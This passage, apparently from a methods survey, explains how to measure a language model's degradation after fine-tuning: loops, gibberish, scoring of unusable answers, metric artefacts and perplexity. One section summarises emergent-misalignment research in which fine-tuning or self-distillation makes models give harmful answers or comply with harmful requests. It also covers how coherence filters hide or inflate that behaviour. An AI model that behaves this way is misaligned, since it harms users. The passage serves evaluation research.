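If all the words in a 1,500-word text are different, every Λ is 1 and H is 10.6. If the text repeats one short loop throughout, H is about 0.03. The essay about kindness scored 0.08, while one on the same topic from the original model scored 4.72. Across all topics, texts from the sixth version averaged 0.79. When Mitchell instead trained each version on the half of the texts with the highest entropy rates, the average was 1.43.

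A fixed cut-off would not work well, because normal values vary with the subject. An article about desalination from the original model scored only 1.65. Comparing responses to the same prompt before and after fine-tuning makes more sense. The estimate is also too high for short texts. Mitchell discarded anything under 1,500 words, which is much longer than most answers on a capability test.

Gibberish is a more serious gap because random words rarely repeat a phrase, so a compression or repetition check would rate them as unusually varied text. Loss of content without exact repetition is also hard to catch. Mitchell found that the sixth version's article on desalination had lost the details of how the membranes are made and that its opening restated the same general point.

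The termination reason is the easiest thing to check, because evaluation software can usually record why a response ended. A looping model usually runs until it reaches the token limit, but so does a working model that needs more tokens to finish its reasoning. Rerunning a few items with a higher limit distinguishes the two. Responses made up of gibberish, a fixed token or a single letter usually end normally, so this check tends to miss them.

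None of these checks compares one reply with another, so they miss a model that gives every prompt the same short answer. An evaluator can catch this by counting how often the most common reply appears. On a 20-item test with the correct letters spread evenly, a good model gives each letter about five times. A model that always answers C gets about five items right, but its most common reply appears 20 times.

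A coherence judge can catch gibberish because it assesses meaning. It needs to be asked about coherence, whereas Llama Guard's task was to find harmful content. It should also be given the whole response, since the essay about kindness reads well at first. Peleg and colleagues gave their judge a baseline by having it compare 100 responses from the damaged model with the original model's responses to the same prompts.

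However, judges can be insensitive to differences between texts. Mitchell had GPT-4o-mini rate the coherence of 240 complete texts from 1 to 5. Texts from the sixth version averaged 2.20 with ordinary training and 2.35 with the entropy filter. The difference was not quite significant (p = 0.058), although the entropy rates differed by a factor of almost two.

A model that loops in one kind of output may still score above the floor on other tests. Mitchell also tested the models on 1,000 questions each from MMLU and GSM8K. Neither score fell significantly over the six rounds of fine-tuning, and the sixth versions still got about 68% and 71%. The score on HellaSwag, which didn't require long text, fell from 73% to about 65%, with most of the drop in the first round. Because a model that can't write 3,000 coherent words may still give a short answer, an evaluator should run these checks on the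 same responses that produced the score.

### Can a loop look fluent?

Some evaluators check whether responses are coherent by having an outside model calculate their perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model gives each token of a text, so lower values mean the text was easier to predict. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and treated high perplexity as a sign of incoherence. This helped them find the checkpoints that answered in single characters, and they recommend reporting perplexity alongside every safety score. The fine-tuned model's own perplexity on a fixed text is a different measurement, which tests how well that model predicts other people's writing.

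A loop can get a very low perplexity, because a model that has just read a sentence several times finds it easy to predict the next copy. Suppose a response repeats a 20-token sentence 50 times. The outside model gives each token a probability of 1/50 the first time and 95% in every later copy. The average negative log-probability is then

(20 × ln 50 − 980 × ln 0.95) / 1,000 ≈ 0.13

and the perplexity is e^0.13, or about 1.1. The first sentence alone has a perplexity of 50, so by this measure the looping response looks far more fluent than a single normal sentence.

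Mitchell's results are weak evidence of the same pattern. On average, GPT-2's predictions were most certain for texts from the most repetitive models and least certain for texts from the most varied ones, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.11). The measure of certainty was the entropy of GPT-2's predictions, which is closely related to perplexity but not identical to it.

A check that flags only high perplexity will tend to catch gibberish and stray single tokens but miss loops. Evaluators who use perplexity should also look for values that are unusually low compared with those of the base model's responses to the same prompts.

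## Should unusable answers count as wrong?

Suppose the researcher also saved a checkpoint of version B halfway through its fine-tuning and tested it on the same 20 prompts. The scorer finds an answer in only 6 of the replies, and 5 of those answers are right. The other 14 replies are loops and gibberish. If the researcher counts them as wrong, the checkpoint scores 25%, compared with the base model's 75%. Leaving them out raises the checkpoint's score to 83%, so it seems to have improved on the base model.

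### Three policies

Counting unusable answers as wrong measures what a user gets, since gibberish doesn't answer the question. *JMed48k* (Xun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 12,484 questions from Japanese licensing exams for health professions and counted refusals, unreadable replies, server errors and missing outputs as wrong. All models are therefore scored on the same questions, and none can raise its score by declining to answer hard ones.

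The policy also penalises some sensible replies. When Xun and colleagues removed the images from questions, GPT-5 models sometimes replied that the figure was missing. That is arguably the best possible reply, but it scored the same as a wrong diagnosis. Server errors also counted against the models, although they are not evidence about a model's medical knowledge.

Excluding unusable answers is meant to measure the model's ability when it does answer. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts to seven systems through the developers' programming interface (API) and through the public chatbot. They excluded empty replies, refusals and anything else without a recognisable answer. This choice hardly mattered, because they could score 101,977 of 102,048 responses (99.9%), and the average gap between API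 and chatbot was 3.4 points. A fine-tuned model that has started to break can produce a much larger share of unusable answers.

The third policy is to report unusable answers separately. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) tested 53 models on 14 kinds of basic arithmetic and listed accuracy and instruction-following in separate columns. Phi-3-mini was only 35.8% accurate but followed instructions 96.6% of the time, so formatting errors probably explain little of its low accuracy.

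For a damaged model, the most useful second number is availability, the share of responses from which the scorer can extract an answer, right or wrong. If a test has N prompts, U usable answers and R right ones, then

R/N = (U/N) × (R/U)

or, in words, accuracy equals availability times accuracy among usable answers. For the checkpoint, this is 30% × 83% = 25%. The table also shows two ways in which the final version B could have scored zero. The last column gives the range of scores that would have been possible on these 20 prompts if every reply had been usable.

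| Model | Usable | Right | Unusable counted wrong | Unusable left out | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20 | 15 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Checkpoint of version B | 6 | 5 | 25% | 83% | 25–95% |
| Version B, if all replies are gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0% | undefined | 0–100% |
| Version B, if all replies are readable wrong answers | 20 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Reporting unusable answers separately is the best policy for a fine-tuned model. Readers can calculate the other two scores from N, U and R, but they can't recover those counts from a single percentage. The researcher can also use all 20 prompts to test whether the number of usable answers changed. The checkpoint lost 14 usable answers and gained none, so the exact McNemar test gives a p-value of about 0.0001.

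A leaderboard, however, needs a single score to rank models, so it has to choose between the two. For that purpose, counting unusable answers as wrong is easier to defend, because leaving them out rewards models for not answering.

Some unusable answers are avoidable. An evaluator can fix a parser that rejects good answers, raise a token limit that is too low, and repeat a call that failed on a server error. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, separates model failures from provider failures. Of its ten missing results, six were unreadable replies, which the evaluators did not rerun because they were real model behaviour, and four were timeouts or rejected requests. The evaluators excluded all ten from the scores but also published the effect of counting unreadable replies as wrong. For Claude Fable 5, this lowered the score from 82.2% to 81.0%.

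### Why leaving answers out biases the score

Leaving out unusable answers does not bias the average score if replies fail at random. But hard prompts may well produce unusable answers more often, for instance because they need longer reasoning, which gives the model more chances to fall into a loop or run out of tokens. The usable answers then come disproportionately from easy prompts.

Suppose a test has ten easy prompts, which a model solves 90% of the time, and ten hard ones, which it solves 40% of the time. Its true accuracy is 65%. Fine-tuning does not change these abilities but makes the replies to two easy prompts and eight hard ones unusable. On average, the model gets 7.2 of the eight remaining easy prompts and 0.8 of the two remaining hard ones right. Its accuracy among usable answers is therefore 80%, which is 15 points higher than before, even though fine-tuning only damaged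 the model.

In general, let x_i be the chance that the model's answer to item *i* is right when it is usable, and a_i the chance that it is usable. In a large test, accuracy among usable answers is close to

E[x] + Cov(a, x)/E[a]

The second term is the bias, which is positive when the model's replies are more often usable on the items it is good at. The covariance is divided by the availability, E[a], so the same covariance gives a larger bias when fewer replies are usable. In the example, the covariance is 0.075 and the availability is 0.5, so the bias is 0.075/0.5 = 0.15, or 15 points.

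*Framing the Narrative* (2026) found a bias of this kind in real data when measuring how a persona's political ideology affects a model's answers. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave a usable rating on only 59% of the prompts with a biography. Most of the unusable answers gave an overview of the issue but no rating. Ratings were missing for 47% of conservative personas and 37% of liberal ones. The estimated effect of ideology was 1.06 across all usable answers and 0.90 in a matched comparison.

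When comparing two models, a researcher can reduce the bias by scoring only the items to which both models gave usable answers. In the example with easy and hard prompts, the undamaged model would also average 80% on those ten items, so the false improvement disappears. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) ran this check on its comparisons of base and fine-tuned models, and the results correlated perfectly with the original ones across 752 combinations of model and behaviour. Conclusions from such a restricted comparison apply only to the kinds of items that the damaged model can still answer, which may be the easy ones.

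Leaving out unusable answers also shrinks the sample. The checkpoint's 83% comes from only six answers, and its Wilson interval runs from 44% to 97%. Detecting a ten-point fall takes around 150 paired items, and at 30% availability a researcher would need about 500 prompts to get that many.

### How much the missing answers could change the score

The checkpoint's possible score ranges from 25% (5 of 20), if all 14 unusable answers would have been wrong, to 95% (19 of 20), if all would have been right. The width of this range always equals the share of unusable answers, here 70 percentage points. The range covers only these 20 prompts. To include sampling uncertainty, we can take the lower end of the Wilson interval for 5 of 20 and the upper end for 19 of 20, which widens the range to 11–99%.

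When few answers are missing, the range is narrow and the choice of policy matters less. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), a study of document classification, Mistral 7B gave an unreadable reply on 2,771 of 38,377 documents, or 7%. Leaving out those documents raised its accuracy by about three points and did not change which of three prompts worked best.

The range for a difference between two models can be wider, because both may have missing answers. The largest possible difference comes from counting one model's missing answers as right and the other's as wrong. The base model has none missing, so the checkpoint's change in accuracy could be anywhere from a loss of 50 points to a gain of 20. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026), a study of AI housing recommendations, used such bounds because one model's parsing failures were twice as common in one condition as in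 another (4.74% against 2.37%).

These bounds are arguably too pessimistic, but any narrower range depends on an assumption about the missing answers. *AMEL* (2026), a study of language models as judges, filled in 5,965 unreadable responses in both extreme ways. It reasonably called neither extreme plausible, since every missing answer would have to push the result in the same direction.

*MIRROR* (2026) shows how much such assumptions can matter. In one of its experiments, failed API calls left 28% of some results missing, apparently not at random. The main result, a reduction in a failure rate between two conditions, was 72.9% with the missing results left out and 55.5% with them counted as wrong. If the missing results are allowed to differ moderately from the observed ones, the reduction could be anywhere from 12.3% to 77.8%. Giving more weight to the kinds of results that often went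 missing left the figure at 72.9%, but weighting can only correct for features that the evaluators recorded.

The cautious end of the range depends on the claim. A researcher claiming that an ability survived fine-tuning should count the missing answers as wrong. If the claim is that a dangerous skill is gone, the researcher should assume that the missing answers could have been right, because counting gibberish as failure would make the model look safer than the evidence supports.

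### Cut-off answers and selective re-grading

In *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, Yang and Hou (2026) collected 2,550 outputs from three Qwen and two DeepSeek models on 150 competition problems from MATH and 150 science questions from ARC-Challenge. Before any output was scored, they recorded why it stopped, how long it was, whether it contained a final answer, and whether the parser could read it. These records did not change when a program, and later a panel of language models, judged which answers were right.

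On MATH, 49 of Qwen's 450 outputs and 5 of DeepSeek's 300 reached the 2,048-token limit without giving an answer. None of the 750 outputs on ARC-Challenge did. Availability on MATH was 88.4% for Qwen and 97.7% for DeepSeek.

When missing answers count as wrong, the program marked 82.9% of Qwen's MATH outputs and 75.0% of DeepSeek's as correct, a 7.9-point lead for Qwen. Leaving out missing answers raises the scores to 93.7% and 76.8% and more than doubles the lead to 16.9 points.

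Yang and Hou also ran DeepSeek on the same problems with a limit of 8,192 tokens. All five responses that had been cut off reached an answer, and three were right. Five cases are too few to generalise from, but raising the limit let Yang and Hou check the missing answers instead of making an assumption about them.

The program could also have rejected right answers it did not recognise, so Yang and Hou had three language models re-grade 164 MATH outputs that it had not marked correct. They counted an answer as correct only if all three models did. At the 2,048-token limit, re-grading moved DeepSeek from 7.9 points behind Qwen to 6.9 points ahead (95% interval 3.1 to 11.2).

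Yang and Hou warn against attributing this reversal to better grading alone, because the judges received 70 of the 75 DeepSeek outputs that the program had not marked correct, but only 24 of Qwen's 77. The judges were also language models, which can agree on a wrong grade.

Most of the unequal coverage comes from the 49 cut-off Qwen outputs, which contained no final answer to re-grade. The judges also missed four other Qwen outputs, which could have raised Qwen's score by at most 0.9 points. If a higher limit had let Qwen get 36 of the 49 right, DeepSeek's lead would have disappeared, even after crediting DeepSeek with the three extra answers it got right. Yang and Hou did not run Qwen on MATH with the higher limit, so it is unknown how many of the 49 Qwen would have gotten right.

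The same mistake is easy to make in a fine-tuning study. A researcher who is surprised by version A's eight failures might check them by hand, find two correct answers that the parser rejected, and raise the score from 12 to 14. If the researcher doesn't also check the base model's five failures, the comparison is biased in version A's favour. The researcher should re-grade both models' failures by the same rule, along with some of the answers the program marked correct.

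### Filters on fine-tuned models

Studies of fine-tuned models often remove broken responses before calculating results. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a model on insecure code made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment. They used a judge model to score each response from 0 to 100 for alignment (roughly, how harmless and helpful it is) and for coherence, and counted a response as misaligned if its alignment was below 30 and its coherence was above 50. Later studies have adopted these criteria.

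The coherence threshold protects against counting gibberish as harmful. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) explains that without it, the measured rate of misalignment would rise whenever a model became less fluent. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reproduces a widely used judge prompt, which describes a score of 0 as nonsensical, irrelevant or incomprehensible. The threshold could therefore also remove fluent replies that ignore the question, although ignoring questions may be an effect of the fine-tuning.

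Studies also differ in how they treat responses that fail, and some leave them out of the denominator. In *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026), a model fine-tuned on aesthetic preferences answered eight prompts 150 times each. The judge rated 918 of the 1,200 responses as coherent, and 54 of those were misaligned, which is 5.9% of the coherent responses and 4.5% of all responses. The difference is small here, but the 5.9% doesn't show that almost a quarter of the responses failed the filter. If a model gave only ten coherent responses out of 1,200 and all ten were harmful, leaving out the incoherent ones would give a misalignment rate of 100%.

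The persona study instead divides by all responses, so incoherent ones count as not misaligned. This can make a model that is losing coherence look as if it is becoming less misaligned. The researchers added a direction linked to misalignment to an ordinary model's internal state, and misalignment at first rose with the strength of the addition. At higher strengths, the model lost fluency and the measured rate fell, although every response that was still coherent at the highest strength was misaligned. In the study's main comparisons of fine-tuned models, every response was coherent, so the threshold made no difference.

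Stricter filters remove more of the evidence that a model has been damaged. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) normally uses a coherence threshold of 50 but raises it to 99 in one set of experiments to keep only clearly coherent answers. It also excludes replies that are mostly Python code, or mostly recipes in an experiment with recipe data, so that a model that is only imitating its training data doesn't count as misaligned. But a model that answers general questions with recipes has been damaged in another way, which the filtered misalignment rate doesn't measure.

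Other filters remove whole models. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) repeatedly trained models to imitate their own responses to prompts that included an extra cue, such as the word "Excellent". Qwen3 14B's rate of compliance with harmful requests rose from 31% to 97%. Models trained for long enough produced degenerate output, so the researchers excluded every model with more than 5% degenerate responses.

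This limit matters because a judge that must label every response as either a refusal or compliance might label a loop as compliance. If at most 5% of responses are degenerate, loops and gibberish can add at most about five points to the compliance rate, so they can't explain the 66-point rise.

A model that answered every request with "FALSE" or a single letter would probably still stay within the limit, because short text does not count as broken under the judge's instructions. Llama Guard often labelled such replies unsafe in the experiments by Vishnubhotla and colleagues.

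Excluding whole models for too many unusable answers also removes collapse from the results. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention the eventual breakdown and plot compliance over the course of training. The exclusion suits their question, which was about safety, but it would be a serious mistake in a study of lost abilities. On a test of 20 prompts, 5% is a single response, so the rule would exclude both version B's halfway checkpoint and a final version B that produced only gibberish. Only version A would remain, and the results would show a moderate decline and no collapse.

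## Can the metric make a gradual decline look like a collapse?

Suppose all 20 of version B's replies are readable, and each takes a sensible approach but makes one or two slips and ends up slightly wrong. The score is still 0 of 20, even though the model is far from broken. If a scoring rule accepts only perfect answers, a small rise in the error rate can take the score from 75% to zero.

### One wrong token in fifty

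Take a task with a 50-token answer in which every token must be right, such as reciting a passage word for word. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets an answer of L tokens completely right with probability

p^L

The table shows what this means for answers of different lengths.

| Tokens right | 1-token answers | 5-token answers | 50-token answers | Expected score on 20 items with 50-token answers | Chance of 0 of 20 |
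|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 95% | 61% | 12.1 | almost none |
| 98% | 98% | 90% | 36% | 7.3 | 0.01% |
| 97% | 97% | 86% | 22% | 4.4 | 0.7% |
| 95% | 95% | 77% | 8% | 1.5 | 20% |
| 90% | 90% | 59% | 0.5% | 0.1 | 90% |

The same loss of nine points in token accuracy looks mild on one-token answers and like a collapse on 50-token answers.

The same calculation can be reversed to estimate the share of tokens a model gets right from its test score. On a test of this kind, the base model's 15 of 20 corresponds to 99.4% of tokens right, and version A's 12 of 20 to 99.0%. Version B scored zero, but its true accuracy could be as high as about 14%, which corresponds to 96% of tokens right. Getting three more tokens wrong per hundred than version A could therefore be enough to explain version B's score.

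The formula's assumption that errors are independent greatly affects the score it predicts. Twenty answers of 50 tokens contain 1,000 tokens, and a model with 90% token accuracy gets 100 of them wrong. The score is 0 of 20 if those errors are spread evenly, five to an answer, but 18 of 20 if they fill two answers and leave the rest perfect. Real errors tend to cluster, because one wrong token often leads to others, so the formula probably exaggerates the fall.

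Many tasks also tolerate some wrong tokens. On a word problem, a model can phrase a step oddly, or correct an earlier mistake, and still reach the right number. For such tasks, L is better understood as the number of steps at which a mistake would make the final answer wrong, which may be five in a solution of 200 tokens.

### What 20 prompts cannot resolve

With 20 prompts, the score moves in steps of five points, so it can't reliably measure small changes near zero. A model with a true accuracy of 2% scores zero about two times in three, and one with a true accuracy of 0.5% does so about nine times in ten. A slow decline from 2% to 0.5% will therefore often look like a flat line at zero. By the rule of three, a 95% chance of seeing at least one right answer requires about 150 prompts at 2% accuracy and about 600 at 0.5%.

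Testing only a few checkpoints makes the fall look even more sudden. Suppose the model's token accuracy starts at 99% and drops one percentage point from each checkpoint to the next. On the 50-token task, a researcher who tests the first six checkpoints would expect roughly 12, 7, 4, 3, 2 and 1 right answers. A researcher who tests only the first and the tenth would probably see about 12 and 0.

### The argument about emergent abilities

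This arithmetic became well known through a dispute about how abilities grow with model size. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so extrapolating from the smaller ones would not predict it. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, cite three-digit addition as an example. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

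*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many such jumps come from the metric. If every sum above had a four-digit answer and errors were independent from digit to digit, the three models would get 32%, 53% and 95% of digits right. That rise is much steadier, given that the third model is 13 times the size of the second.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested the argument on four GPT-3 models, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. When the answer had four or five digits, accuracy jumped at the largest model. Rescoring the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to get the right answer, made the improvement smooth. For an answer of L tokens, each correct with probability p, this distance is roughly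 L(1 − p), so it changes in proportion to the error rate per token. With more test items, the small models that had seemed to score zero turned out to do better than chance.

A review of BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities researchers had identified in it appeared under just two metrics, exact string match and multiple-choice accuracy. Schaeffer and colleagues also created jumps on purpose by changing the metric. They trained small networks to reconstruct images, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the images with an error below a chosen cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly.

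All of this concerns models of different sizes, so applying it to a model damaged by fine-tuning is an inference. The formula p^L applies whether token accuracy rises or falls, but it makes a gradual decline look like a collapse only if token accuracy falls gradually during fine-tuning and the errors are spread over many answers.

Elhady and colleagues (2025), whose experiment Berti and colleagues describe, came close to testing this directly. They continued training Llama 2 7B on text in another language, such as Basque, with or without some English mixed in. Without English, the probabilities the model gave to multiple-choice options showed that its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones started to deteriorate immediately. Accuracy showed the damage only at around step 3,000, because the model's top choice didn't change until the deterioration had gone far enough.

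The same experiment also found a loss that was actually fast. Within 2,000 steps of training without English, the model lost almost all of its ability to infer simple rules from examples in the prompt. When 20% of the training data was English, it kept over 94% of this ability.

### Jumps that survive a change of metric

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested many checkpoints on 12 datasets. They compared the scores with the pre-training loss, which is the average negative log-probability per token of the training text. On eight datasets, performance improved steadily as the loss fell. The other four datasets were school and professional exams and word problems, in English and Chinese. On these, the models did no better than guessing until the loss fell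 to about 2.2.

On the two exam datasets, Du and colleagues replaced accuracy with the probability of the right answer and with the Brier score, which measures squared error in the probabilities. Neither change removed the tipping point. They also disputed Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that emergence disappeared on four BIG-Bench tasks under the Brier score. They argued that only the largest model beat random guessing on those tasks, so the smooth improvement among the smaller models was not progress on the tasks.

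Du and colleagues' curve bends at the tipping point, a loss of 2.2, and performance climbs gradually as loss falls further. A decline that retraced the same curve would also be gradual until performance reached chance, where it would stay. The result is good evidence that some floors are real, but weaker evidence that models fall to them suddenly.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer a third explanation. They trained the same small model hundreds of times with different random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the data. On long additions, the runs fell into two groups, one mostly succeeding and the other mostly failing. As the models grew, the share of successful runs increased gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. A researcher who trains one model of each size can therefore see a sudden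 breakthrough or a steady rise, depending on the seeds.

The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues scored each answer by the loss on its worst token, a continuous counterpart of exact match. They found the same pattern in a pretrained model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, after they randomly reinitialized its last attention layer and output layer and trained it on news mixed with MMLU-like questions, using 80 seeds for each mixture. When questions made up 10% of the data, some runs scored near 0% on MMLU because they had failed to learn the answer format, while the others scored 25% or more. The log-probabilities of the answers also clustered (p < 0.001), so the split is a real difference between the models, although models that differ in format don't necessarily differ in knowledge.

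If damage works the same way, the risk of collapse could rise smoothly with the learning rate even though each run either collapses or doesn't. A researcher who fine-tunes only once at each learning rate might then report a sharp threshold that would move with another seed. This too is an inference, because Zhao and colleagues studied learning rather than damage.

Other evidence is mixed. A survey by Berti and colleagues reports that Gu and colleagues (2025) found abrupt transitions in how many facts a model memorises as the model grows and as the share of fact-rich training data rises, and that these transitions also appear in the loss. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports discontinuities in continuous internal measures. But the survey also describes an analysis by Sun and Wang (2025) that found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks,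 six tested with 1,186 models and six harder ones with 4,569.

The survey's most relevant case of damage is model compression. Ma and colleagues (2026) compared about 40 methods for shrinking models and found that performance declined gradually up to a critical point and then collapsed. For pruning that sets individual weights to zero, that point came when 55–65% of the weights had been removed. This result comes from compression rather than fine-tuning, but it makes it hard to argue that every collapse is an artefact of scoring. Schaeffer and colleagues don't argue that, and they explicitly leave open the possibility that some abilities appear abruptly.

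### Measures that still move at the floor

Once exact-match accuracy has reached zero, it can't fall any further, but other measures can still show whether the model is getting worse.

To measure the probability of the correct answer, the software feeds the model the reference answer one token at a time and records the probability of each next token, given the correct tokens before it. If a model gives every correct token a probability of 90%, its average log-probability per token is −0.11. For a model that gives each one 50%, the average is −0.69. On 20 prompts with 50-token answers, both models would almost always get only 0 or 1 answers exactly right, but their log-probabilities are easy to tell apart.

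Like option likelihoods, this measure doesn't require the model to generate text, so a model that falls into loops could still score well. If the reference answer has a high probability but accuracy is zero, the problem is probably in generation. However, the evaluator needs access to the model's probabilities, and a correct answer worded differently from the reference gets no credit.

On multiple-choice items, the evaluator also has to look at the wrong options. Du and colleagues point out that right and wrong options can become more probable together, in which case the model is better at predicting exam-style text but no better at choosing the right answer.

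**Brier score.** For N items with C options each, the Brier score is

(1/N) Σ_i Σ_j (y_ij − ŷ_ij)²

Here ŷ_ij is the probability the model gives to option *j* of item *i*, and y_ij is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better. Suppose a model gives the right option the same probability on every four-option item and splits the remaining probability equally among the wrong ones.

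| Probability of the right option | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 100% | 0.12 |
| 40% | 100% | 0.48 |
| 28% | 100% | 0.69 |
| 22% | 0% | 0.81 |

Accuracy does not reflect the decline until the last six points, over which it drops to zero. In a real test, the probabilities differ from item to item, so the items would fail at different times and accuracy would fall more gradually.

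The Brier score can also change when a model's capability has not. Du and colleagues compare a model that always gives each of four options 25% with one that always puts all its probability on A. Neither model's answers depend on the question. If the correct letters are spread evenly, both have 25% accuracy, which is the floor, but the first has a Brier score of 0.75 and the second has 1.5. A damaged model that moves from even guessing to a fixed letter would therefore appear to get twice as bad. Any score above 0.75 on four-option items is best read as "no better than guessing".

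Token edit distance gives partial credit, which distinguishes a near miss from nonsense, but it doesn't measure how far the meaning is off. Berti and colleagues give the example of 4,237 + 5,487, which is 9,724. An answer of 2,724 may be only one edit away, but it is wrong by 7,000. Some partial-credit metrics are nearly as abrupt as exact match. BLEU, a score for translations, multiplies the shares of matching one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences, so an answer with no matching four-word sequence gets zero. In Schaeffer and colleagues' simulations, BLEU and the summary metric ROUGE-L-Sum both fell sharply when the error rate per token rose only slightly.

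### Continuous does not mean gradual

A continuous measure can still make a gradual decline look steep. A language model gives every possible token a raw score, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. With two candidates, a logit difference of 3 in favour of the right one gives it a probability of 95%, a difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of −3 gives 5%. If the difference falls by one at each checkpoint, a plot of it is a straight line, but the probability changes little at first and then drops from 88% to 12% within four checkpoints.

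Prakash and Dontabhaktuni (2026), in *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, attribute sudden jumps during fine-tuning to this effect. They trained small models on ten hand-picked sentences where the right word has a close rival, such as "longing" and "yearning". In one model, a score based on the output probabilities jumped by 0.69 in a single training step, while the gap between the two words' logits changed by only 0.009. Jumps also occurred in another model whose word representations were frozen, so reorganisation of those representations can't have caused them.

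The evidence for the softmax explanation is weak, however. The measured gap leaves out the lengths of the word vectors, so it isn't the model's actual logit difference, and a change of 0.009 in that difference would alter the odds between the two words by less than 1%. With LoRA, the jumps disappeared in two models but remained on all ten sentences in a Llama model, a result Prakash and Dontabhaktuni cannot explain. All the jumps they measured were improvements, and they warn against extending their numbers to ordinary fine-tuning.

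The scale of a graph can also make a large change look small. Berti and colleagues object that Schaeffer and colleagues, in their experiment with more test items, plotted accuracy on a logarithmic axis, which makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look modest. That is still a large change for someone who uses the model. A smooth curve in log-probability and a sudden fall in accuracy can both correctly describe the same model, and accuracy is often what matters in use.

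### Perplexity on fixed text

Perplexity can also measure how well the damaged model itself predicts a fixed set of human-written sentences. This check is easy to run because it requires no answer key or generated replies.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, used perplexity to find models that editing had wrecked. They edited individual facts in GPT-2-XL, GPT-J and Llama 2 7B with ROME, starting each time from the unedited model. Most edits did little harm, but 107 different edits each destroyed at least one of the three models. In the worst case for Llama 2, a single edit raised perplexity from 37 to 7,751. The model's score on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, fell from 68% to 0.1%, and two multiple-choice scores fell almost to the level of guessing. *Rebuilding ROME* traced sudden collapses under ROME to the method's original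 code, so the number of destructive edits probably reflects a software fault more than a general fragility of language models.

To check whether perplexity tracks ability, Yang and colleagues used various editing methods to produce 23 levels of damage in each model, with perplexities from normal to about 50,000. Higher perplexity went with lower scores on every task. The correlation was weaker for Natural Questions and SQuAD2.0, two question-answering tests on which Llama 2's scores reached the floor at fairly low levels of damage. With more damage, perplexity kept rising, but the scores could not fall any further.

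Another of their experiments shows how differently tasks can react to the same damage. They used a method called MEMIT to make 107 ordinary edits to Llama 2, one after another, which raised perplexity from 37 to 100. The last column shows how much of the original score above the floor was left.

| Task | Floor | Before | After | Left above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA (two options) | 50% | 78.5% | 70.7% | 73% |
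| LAMBADA (last word) | 0% | 68.1% | 49.2% | 72% |
| HellaSwag (four options) | 25% | 57.1% | 47.5% | 70% |
| SQuAD2.0 (partial credit) | 0% | 20.4% | 6.9% | 34% |
| MMLU, four subjects (four options) | 25% | 36.9% | 28.3% | 28% |
| Natural Questions (exact match) | 0% | 18.6% | 1.2% | 6% |

A researcher who tested only on PIQA would report a moderate decline, while one who tested only on Natural Questions would report something close to a collapse. On 20 prompts from Natural Questions, this model would get none right about 79% of the time. The scoring rule probably explains part of the difference, since Natural Questions is the only test here that requires an exact match on a free-form answer. It can't explain all of it, because scores on MMLU and SQuAD2.0 also fell a long way. The model started with low scores on all three tests, so its scores had less room to fall before they reached the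 floor.

Yang and colleagues conclude that MEMIT preserved the model's capabilities in this experiment, which is hard to reconcile with the result on Natural Questions. They treated a perplexity above 1,000 as a sign of collapse, and this model's perplexity was only 100. They say that perplexity is meant to detect drastic changes and is not a precise measure of ability. A researcher who wants to detect smaller losses should compare the edited model's perplexity with the base model's rather than with a fixed limit.

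For drastic damage, perplexity has clear advantages over some other checks. Yang and colleagues compared two edited versions of GPT-2-XL, one collapsed and one healthy. The two scored similarly on a measure of how varied their word sequences were (612 and 643), because the collapsed model's text was not especially repetitive. But perplexity was 6,275 for the collapsed model and 68 for the healthy one. The size of the text sample made little difference to the correlations, and Yang and colleagues used 50 sentences for quick checks.

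Later work shows that perplexity can also miss serious damage. Elhady and colleagues trained versions of Llama 2 with and without English. These versions had almost identical perplexity on new text in the target language, but their accuracy on multiple-choice tests in that language differed by up to seven points. Perplexity looked normal because the test text resembled the training data, which the model was still learning to predict. Someone who fine-tunes a model on medical questions should therefore measure perplexity on other kinds of text too. Even then, a normal value doesn't prove that the model can still reason or follow examples.

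## What do measurements during fine-tuning show?

Fine-tuning changes a model through hundreds or thousands of small updates, but most tests look only at the model before the first update and after the last. Version A went from 15 right answers to 12. If the researcher had also tested checkpoints along the way, the scores could have followed any of these paths:

| Updates completed | 0 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 |
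|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady slide | 15 | 14 | 13 | 13 | 12 |
| Sudden drop | 15 | 15 | 15 | 12 | 12 |
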